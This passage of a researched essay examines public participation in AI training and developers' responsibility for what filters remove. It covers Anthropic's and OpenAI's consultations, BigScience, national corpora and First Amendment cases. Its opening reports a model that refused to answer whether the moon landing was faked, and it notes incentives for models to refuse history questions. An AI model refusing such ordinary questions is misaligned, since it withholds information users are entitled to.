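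The team then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed almost identically in mathematics and general knowledge, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why the evidence shows that it was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. The two models' political leanings did not measurably differ. Huang and colleagues found the public's model slightly less representative of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Anthropic reports that both models' answers were closer to liberals' views than to conservatives', so having a representative sample of people write the rules did not produce a politically representative model.

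The researchers decided everything else, including the pre-training data, the wording of the final principles and the questions used in training. Anthropic concedes that using the same questions for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those questions. The researchers didn't ask participants how to settle conflicts between principles and left that to the model.

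The public's influence on Anthropic's products has been small. In March 2024 the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial models, according to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri complains that the much longer constitution of January 2026 neither mentions the experiment nor contains any of its lessons. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Abiri also recasts the 50% overlap as 50% divergence. That reads too much into the figure, because participants never voted on most of Anthropic's principles and so can't be said to have rejected the ones that nobody proposed.

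Anthropic has since held discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, the company says it hopes these discussions "might inform" the constitution and its training. Anthropic still decides what to do with the groups' advice.

### OpenAI's survey of preferences

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers rather than write rules. A third of the participants were in the United States, and all could read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained each ranking.

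A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Some of this agreement may be circular, because OpenAI had trained that model on data about human preferences. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Researchers and models turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals expressed what they had meant.

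According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual voter targeting. This is a good reason, because someone ranking four answers to one request has no cause to think about what happens when a campaign sends a million requests like it.

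In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published criteria that the same participants had written and rated for 986 requests. The full collection keeps conflicting views. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion told the model to avoid religious commentary unless asked, and another told it to include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible and highly rated criteria per request. For this question, it dropped both and kept criteria calling for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

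Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the group. The process had already put new ideas at a disadvantage, because when a participant wrote in a criterion, only that participant rated it.

### Whether consultation shares any power

In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell objects that exercises like these seek democratic legitimacy without democratic control. His example is OpenAI's earlier call for experiments in "democratic process", which invited the public to consider how a model should present disputed views, a question the companies would be glad to be rid of. The call left out who decides when to release a model and who gets the money, and the results would not bind the company.

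Borrowing a distinction from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, Farrell argues that a sample that resembles the population can supply information about what the population thinks, but has no authority from the population to act for it. The population can't hold the sample to account either, and the members have usually dispersed before anyone hears what they concluded. Farrell suspects that engineers like representative samples because their everyday work is building small, imperfect models of large things. He has met many sincere idealists in the field and doesn't attribute the preference to cynicism.

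Both companies' exercises fit his description. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI, but OpenAI overruled the participants on tailored political content.

A defender of consultation can reply that the results have some influence even when they aren't binding. Both companies released their data, so outsiders can see where a published rule departs from what participants wanted and ask for an explanation. Binding results would not obviously be more democratic, since no electorate chose those thousand people. OpenAI's worry about political targeting also shows that the majority view can be a poor guide to policy when judgements are made in isolation.

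That last reply justifies overruling the participants, but it does not show that the company should do so. An election regulator could have made the same judgement and answered to a parliament for it. Abiri therefore wants public institutions to hold the authority. Citizens might draft the constitutions used in training, and public bodies might interpret them case by case. He admits that the form is unsettled. It is least settled for a model sold worldwide, where someone must first decide which public does the drafting. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults for different perspectives and value systems. Gutmann's principles would still matter, because a national majority could use its own set of defaults to hide the voting ban.

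### BigScience and the choice of sources

Neither company let the public choose pre-training text, but BigScience, a year-long research collaboration that began in May 2021, let its participants do so. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that more than a thousand people took part, with working groups on governance, sourcing, privacy and law. They wanted a multilingual model on the scale of GPT-3, trained on better documented and more representative data.

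Volunteers proposed sources they knew. Some of them came from networks such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Three or more fluent speakers could add a language to the project if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing. About 62% of the finished corpus came from sources that people had chosen and documented. The rest came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, and fluent speakers adjusted the filters for each language. If three volunteers had spoken the language of the museum's country, they could have added the museum's site to the list themselves, and it would not have been removed by an English-language filter.

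The weakness of this method is that it depends on who volunteers. The corpus covers 46 human languages but not German, Russian, Japanese or Korean. English makes up about 30% of it, while the Niger-Congo languages, which hundreds of millions of Africans speak, make up less than 0.1%. Volunteers could choose which Yoruba texts to include, but only from those already available.

The participants were also mostly researchers, and no community had elected them. The workshop drew people from 60 countries, but Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* that they "necessarily represent but a small portion" of the world's cultural and social contexts. They also warn that whoever writes the first standards tends to protect their own interests. To correct for this, they based some of their values on human rights documents,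 though they noted that scholars dispute how universal those documents are. They added that local knowledge should take precedence in local decisions.

Jernite and colleagues propose a permanent Data Stewardship Organization in which people who write, hold and use language data would make decisions together. Communities would have the right to control whether their language data enters public resources and to share in the benefits. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia had pressed for fair shares, because fully open data lets a rich company profit from a poor community's texts.

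A right to withhold text can also leave gaps in the historical record, though. If the minority's village association kept its members' testimony out of the corpus, perhaps for good reasons, the model would learn about the first election mainly from the ministry. Someone would also have to decide who speaks for the village.

### Public and national corpora

Public institutions can build a corpus without asking volunteers. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, the Swiss model, and their researchers chose the datasets. The team wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" to guide answers on controversial subjects, drawing on national traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building, and asked a small sample of residents whether they agreed with its principles. Swiss citizens did not choose the texts or the rules, but they have access to the training data.

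Libraries offer another way to select texts. In 2025 Harvard's library released almost a million public-domain books, about 242 billion tokens, in a project funded by Microsoft and OpenAI. Generations of librarians had chosen those books for scholars at one American university. Norway's National Library collects more broadly, because the law requires publishers to deposit whatever they publish. Its staff don't have to judge whether a pamphlet is accurate or well written, so legal deposit is nearly the opposite of a quality filter. It still misses people who never published and works that no one has digitised.

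Legal deposit also doesn't settle whether a work may be used to train a model. An author deposits a book because the law requires it, and may object to a model learning from it. A study commissioned by Norway's government found in 2024 that copyrighted newspapers and non-fiction improved Norwegian models, whereas fiction could make them slightly worse.

South Korea treats language and culture as public infrastructure. Since 2020 the National Institute of Korean Language, a state body, has published collections of newspapers, books and everyday conversation under the name Modu Corpus, or "everyone's corpus". Developers can apply to use them. In 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build national models and offered them computing power and data. It valued independence highly, and in January 2026 it dropped the team led by the internet company Naver, whose model reused a component from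 Alibaba's Qwen. The independence test covered where a model's parts came from but not whose account of Korean history the model had learned, and officials and companies made the choices without citizens.

The case for such programmes is strongest where a language has little text online. Without a public corpus, what models learn about the country depends on foreign companies' filters or on whichever local publisher produces the most text. A national corpus also suits Gutmann's theory better than a global model can, because a country has a body of citizens who can share authority with archivists, teachers and historians.

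It also gives a government something worth taking control of. In 2015 the South Korean government under President Park Geun-hye announced that a single state-written history textbook would replace the competing ones from private publishers. Many historians refused to take part, and critics feared that the book would soften the record of her father, Park Chung-hee, who had ruled as a dictator. Her successor scrapped the textbook in 2017. South Korea is a democracy with a free press, and a one-party state would meet much less resistance to such a plan.

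Defenders of national models can point out that the dispute ended after voters changed the government, and that historians stayed independent enough to object. Having libraries and universities keep the corpus, instead of a ministry, would help preserve that independence, as would leaving people free to use other models. Publishing the corpus also helps, but less than publishing a textbook does. Korean historians could read the state's draft in a few days and list its faults, but nobody can read a billion documents. Whoever keeps a national corpus would therefore also have to publish a log of what they add and remove, and at whose request.

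## Whether developers should bear responsibility

A log of text added to or removed from a corpus is useful only if someone has to answer for its entries. For most models, it is unclear who should, partly because several organisations handle the text and "responsible" has several meanings.

Suppose that 40 web pages, all in English, describe a law that barred a minority from voting in their country's first election. A museum there wrote one of the pages, and villagers' descendants wrote the others, mostly in the first person. Common Crawl collected all 40. A dataset maker applied a filter that keeps the 9% of pages most like school lessons. The filter discarded all 40 but kept 30 of a government ministry's pages, which say that the minority "did not take part". A company trained a model on the dataset and now sells an assistant that tells students everyone could vote.

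### Cause, blame and repair

People are causally responsible for the wrong answer if it would not have happened without their choices. The dataset maker and the company meet this test. The villagers might meet it too, because their pages could have passed the filter if they had written them like encyclopedia entries. But nobody would blame the villagers for not writing that way.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, while legal responsibility is whatever duty or penalty the law imposes, whether or not anyone is to blame. In many countries, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if it took every care. Some real faults also have no legal consequences. The student probably couldn't sue the company for leaving out the voting ban, though a false claim that a living politician had committed a crime could be defamation.

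Someone can have a duty to explain and correct a past choice without being to blame for it. A carmaker that could not have foreseen a fault in its brakes is not to blame for the first crash, but once it knows about the fault, it owes drivers an explanation and a recall. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued similarly in 2006 that people who buy clothes made in sweatshops do not deserve the blame that a factory owner does, but share a responsibility to help change the system. In her account, how much each person owes depends on their power over the system, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act with others.

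### Control, knowledge and a reasonable alternative

Philosophers since Aristotle have excused people who had no control over what happened or could not have known about it, though ignorance does not excuse someone who had good reason to check. Many also hold that people are to blame only if they had a reasonable alternative. Harry Frankfurt disputed this in 1969 with imagined cases in which someone acts willingly but could not have done otherwise. That dispute matters little here because everyone involved had other options, and the difficulty is how much they would have had to give up to take them.

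The museum controlled what it published and whether crawlers could collect it, but not the filter, which it probably didn't know existed. It could have written like an encyclopedia, but it would be unreasonable to ask villagers to stop writing as witnesses so that a classifier would accept their accounts. A newspaper that blocks crawlers does so knowingly, though it has a fair reason if selling its archive pays for its reporting. The ministry is the site owner most open to blame, if it knew that its account was false.

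Common Crawl controls, within limits, which pages enter its archive. Baack points out that its crawler cannot discover a page linked only from a Facebook post, because Facebook blocks the crawler. The main crawl engineer told Baack that, with more time and resources, the first thing to address would be the diversity of languages and regions. If the 40 pages had never entered the archive, Common Crawl would bear some responsibility, though less than a wealthier organisation would. But it collected all 40 and had no control over what happened to them afterwards.

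The dataset maker chose the filter and its threshold. It did not know about the voting ban, but it had reason to expect losses of this kind, because researchers had shown by 2022 that such filters favour some people's writing over others'. It could have set a lower threshold or ranked pages within each topic. Whether it deserves blame also depends on what it told the dataset's users. EleutherAI, which released the Pile, is a research lab that makes no consumer products. Baack reports that many other developers used the Pile's filtered web text without engaging with the filter's problems.

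The company that sells the assistant chose the dataset, knew that students would ask about history and could have tested the answers. It may have had little choice about using filtered web text. Baack notes that even the BigScience team included some because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. But the company could have added other sources or checked what was missing. It is to blame if it sold the assistant to schools without checking its answers about history, though not for the discarding of the pages, which it never saw.

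### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two common solutions. One is to blame whoever is at the top, even if that person did not know about the decision or could not have stopped it. The other is to blame the whole group, which hides the difference between someone who designed a policy and someone who typed it up. He argued for judging individuals by what each contributed and excusing those who acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He was sceptical of officials who said someone else would have done the same.

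In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. She added that people blame the computer and treat bugs as if no one could have prevented them. A developer who says "the filter removed it" is making a similar excuse.

Training data makes the problem harder in one respect, because the museum, Common Crawl, the dataset maker and the company have no common superior. Thompson's officials worked for the same government, so a minister or a parliament could at least ask all of them for an explanation. *Responsibly Training Foundation Models*, a proposal for a 2025 workshop by Scheuerman, Zhao and colleagues, still listed how to assign responsibility for curating large datasets among its open questions.

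Thompson's method can still be used to assign responsibility within a company. The Mozilla Foundation distinguishes the managers, designers and engineers who decide what a model should do from the data workers who carry out their instructions, often in insecure jobs. A rater who follows an instruction to prefer confident answers contributes to the student's wrong answer, but whoever wrote the instruction bears most of the responsibility.

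### Sharing responsibility with Common Crawl

Baack's 2024 report for Mozilla argues that Common Crawl and the companies that build models share responsibility for making generative AI trustworthy. Common Crawl's director told Baack that removing pages to change a model's behaviour is the wrong approach, and that developers should deal with the problem "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". Removing pages for the sake of chatbots would also make its archive less useful to everyone else.

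Baack accepts that Common Crawl is unlikely to become more selective. But its archive favours sites with many links, so it is not neutral. By 2023 the organisation was also promoting its role in AI, and its redesigned homepage briefly highlighted that it had supplied 82% of the raw tokens used to train GPT-3. Common Crawl can hardly take credit for that contribution and also say that the effects are none of its concern.

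Baack proposes modest duties for Common Crawl. It could publicise the archive's gaps more clearly, open up its governance and let communities suggest pages that its link rankings miss. It could also change its terms of use to require anyone who trains a model on the archive to acknowledge it, which would force some disclosure from companies that now publish nothing about their sources.

Baack argues that AI companies should document their filters, remove harmful text without also removing harmless text by marginalised groups, and be able to choose among versions filtered for different cultures. He also proposes that independent intermediaries maintain filtered versions of the archive. The popular versions were built for particular models and, when he wrote, their creators had not updated them in response to criticism. In the voting-ban case, restoring the 40 pages once to a maintained dataset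 would help every developer who later trained on it.

Shared responsibility need not be equal. By Young's criteria, a large developer bears much more responsibility than Common Crawl, which had three employees when Baack collected his data, because the developer has more power over the finished assistant and earns more from it.

### The case for holding developers responsible

Developers choose which text to train on, how often to repeat it and when a model is ready to sell. Even if competition forces them to pursue the best test scores, it does not excuse choosing the more damaging of two text filters when both lead to about the same scores.

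Developers also profit from the result, which is a better reason to make them pay for repairs than to blame them. If finding and restoring the lost pages costs money, it is fairer to charge the company that sells the assistant than the village association. But profit does not prove fault, and a volunteer who releases a careless model for free can do as much harm as a company.

If a company keeps its training data secret, only that company can check what is missing from it. Outsiders can test its models, but a wrong answer about an election does not reveal which step in building the model caused it. Historians can help check data that a developer publishes, so a developer that keeps its data secret has a greater duty to check it.

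Leaving training data alone also has effects. Waight and colleagues found that public training data contained news scripted by China's government, and that commercial models had memorized wording from it. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, highlights their argument that a model launders this material by separating it from its source. Unlike a reader of a state newspaper, a chatbot's user cannot see who published the material. Developers might reply that failing to remove propaganda is not as bad as writing it, and that they did not intend the influence. Both points reduce the blame for past inaction, but they are less persuasive now that researchers have published the evidence and asked developers to pay more attention to their data.

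### The case against

The most practical objection to holding developers responsible is that nobody can read trillions of words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 150,000 years of full-time work to read the corpus behind Olmo 3. One might blame a textbook editor for failing to notice 40 missing pages, but it would be absurd to blame a developer for the same oversight. Still, the size of a corpus doesn't excuse a developer from checking samples and testing the model's answers. A developer who chooses to train on more text than anyone can read also chooses to depend on filters, and should know how they behave.

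Another defence is that society wrote the text, so society, not the developer, is responsible for a model's account of history. This has some merit for prejudices found across the web, because a developer didn't create them and may not know how to remove them. It fails in the voting-ban case, because people did write about the ban and the filter removed what they wrote. When a developer keeps about one document in eighty, the result reflects the developer's selection as well as society's writing.

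Developers can also point out that users are free to consult other sources. A student writing an essay should do so, and a teacher who accepts every answer a chatbot gives shares the blame. However, people rarely check an answer unless it seems doubtful, and a fluent statement that everyone could vote gives them no reason to. Consulting a second chatbot may not help, because many developers have relied on the same few filtered versions of Common Crawl, so their models can easily have the same gap.

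The objection with the most political weight is that making developers responsible for civic content encourages them to censor it. A company that faces a fine whenever its model gets history wrong has an incentive to make the model refuse questions about history or repeat whatever the government says. Organised groups could also exploit the penalties. If 10,000 supporters of a ministry complain about an answer that mentions a voting ban, and three villagers complain about one that omits it, a nervous company might side with the larger group.

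This is a good reason not to punish companies for individual answers about contested history. It is a much weaker reason to demand nothing of them, because they already decide what to remove and can do so without telling anyone. Companies can be required to explain a filter and investigate a documented error without being told which account of the founding to prefer. A government can still use a demand for explanations to pressure a company, so courts have to be able to stop it.

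### Curation as protected speech

In the United States, a developer can argue that choosing text is a form of speech, which the First Amendment protects from the government. The leading case, the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), concerned laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021 to limit how large social media companies could remove, demote or label users' posts. The Texas law, for example, barred them from doing so because of a post's viewpoint.

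The justices unanimously set aside two lower courts' judgments, one for the laws' challengers and one against them, because neither court had properly considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also gave the lower courts guidance beyond that formal holding. She wrote that when Facebook or YouTube applies its own standards to decide which posts to show, it makes expressive choices much as a newspaper editor does, even if it accepts nearly everything. A state, she wrote, may not override those choices "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

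The Supreme Court left open how this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion, also questioned whether a person has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model decides what is hateful. The filter in the voting-ban case closely resembles this example, with "educational" in place of "hateful". Justice Samuel Alito also doubted that decisions by AI are as expressive as those by people, since even an AI's programmers may not understand its decisions.

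Later rulings have been cautious. A 2024 California law stops platforms from showing children personalised feeds without a parent's consent, and an industry group challenged it. In September 2025 a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Nelson (2025), *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, declined to block that part of the law. The court described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' preferences. It also said that *Moody* "left open the outer limits" of which feeds are expressive, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, a report by EPIC, a privacy organisation that supported the state.

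Google, Meta and TikTok then sued separately. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, ruled that they had not shown, at that early stage, that their feeds were expressive. The companies said their feeds conveyed roughly the message that users would find the content interesting. The judge replied that the companies relied on models to predict what would keep people engaged, and called the result "a mirror" of users' perceived interests. He was not persuaded by the argument that employees had made expressive decisions when they designed the algorithms, such as the decision to maximise engagement. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, calls the ruling a blow to the platforms' First Amendment rights.

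None of these rulings decided whether selecting training text is speech. A filter that a developer tunes to raise test scores somewhat resembles a feed that maximises engagement. But it applies one standard to every page, whoever the user is, and in that respect it is more like the community standards that Kagan's opinion protected. A developer that deliberately removed socialist or nationalist writing would have a stronger claim to protection than one whose classifier removed the villagers' pages by accident, so the law might protect deliberate political slant more than careless omissions.

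The law is also unsettled on whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's death, declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment generally covers such output, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib argued the opposite in 2024, reasoning that no person intends to communicate what a model happens to write.

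Companies face less uncertainty about duties to disclose facts, but some remains. When xAI challenged California's training-data law, it argued that the state was indirectly trying to influence its models' viewpoints. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Judge Jesus Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support this. He added that consumers were entitled to consider perceived political bias in training data when choosing a model. But he applied a fairly demanding test of whether the law required more than its purpose needed, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

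Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, conclude that legislators should ask companies for facts rather than judgements. They cite a 2024 decision that blocked a California law requiring social media companies to report how they handled hate speech, racism and misinformation. By the same reasoning, a state could more safely require a developer to list its sources than to assess whether its treatment of a country's founding was biased.

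Developers may still be morally responsible for a selection they have a legal right to make. A newspaper editor can legally leave the voting ban out of a history supplement, but readers may still blame the editor for it. Developers who claim this right also weaken one of their excuses, since they cannot easily say both that the selection expresses their views and that it merely reflects society. In court, they may get neither immunity nor speech protection. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, considers content that a platform adds itself, which may not be covered by the legal immunity the platform has for users' posts. The commentary warns that Davila's order casts doubt on whether the platform would gain speech protection in exchange.

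### What workable duties would catch

Developers could accept the following duties voluntarily, or governments and customers could require some of them. The table shows how each one would apply to the 40 lost pages.

| Duty | What would happen in the voting-ban case |
|---|---|
| Document sources and filters | A historian who already knew about the pages could find out which filter removed them |
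| Test effects before release | Testers would notice if they asked about the first election or sampled discarded pages by country |
| Give reasons for contested choices | Nobody would notice, because the developer did not know it had made a contested choice |
| Allow an outside audit | Auditors would notice if they could search the discarded text and knew the country's history |
| Offer a route for correction | A villager could report the error, but only after students had received the wrong answer |

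Documentation is the easiest measure to require and the least likely to reveal a loss by itself. It would be more useful if it included counts by region. If a filter kept 9% of all pages but only 1% of those from the minority's region, the difference would prompt someone to investigate. Baack similarly recommends an overview of where a dataset's text comes from. xAI objects that training datasets are trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), but regional totals would not fully reveal how a dataset was made.

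How well testing works depends on where the testers look. Suppose the filter discarded 10 billion pages, 50,000 of them about the museum's country. If reviewers read 100,000 discarded pages chosen at random from the whole web, the chance that they would find any of the 40 pages is about 0.04%. If they instead read 500 random discarded pages about each of 200 countries, also 100,000 in total, the chance is about 33%. At three minutes a page, either review would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's working time, which a large developer can afford. Language models could search far more of the discarded text for claims missing from the remaining text, and people could check the results.

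A duty to give reasons becomes useful once someone has found the loss, because the company would then have to explain why its assistant repeats the ministry's wording or gives the voting ban one sentence in an account of the founding. American courts might not let a state compel such explanations, because the explanations are judgements, but a school system could ask for them before buying the assistant.

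Outside auditors are best placed to find problems that the developer has no incentive to look for. They need access to the discarded pages as well as the finished corpus, so developers would have to keep a record of what they removed. The choice of auditors matters as much as their access. Engineers in California would probably miss the voting ban, which a historian from the country would know to ask about, but the audit might be worthless if the ministry chose the historian.

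Correction is the duty most likely to catch this error, because the people who know about the ban have a reason to report it. The company should judge their reports on evidence, such as the text of the old election law, rather than on the number of complaints. It should also publish its decisions, because the ministry can request corrections too. The company could correct the assistant within days by giving it the law's text whenever someone asks about the election, and could restore the pages to the training data for its next model. Without documentation, however, it would not know which filter to change and might lose the pages again in the next version.

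These duties should grow with a developer's reach. A student who adapts an open model at home can reasonably do no more than state which model and data they used. A company whose assistant is used by millions of pupils can pay for tests, audits and staff to investigate complaints. It should also tell the dataset maker about the lost pages and help pay to restore them. Otherwise, every other model trained on that dataset will keep producing the claim that everyone could vote.
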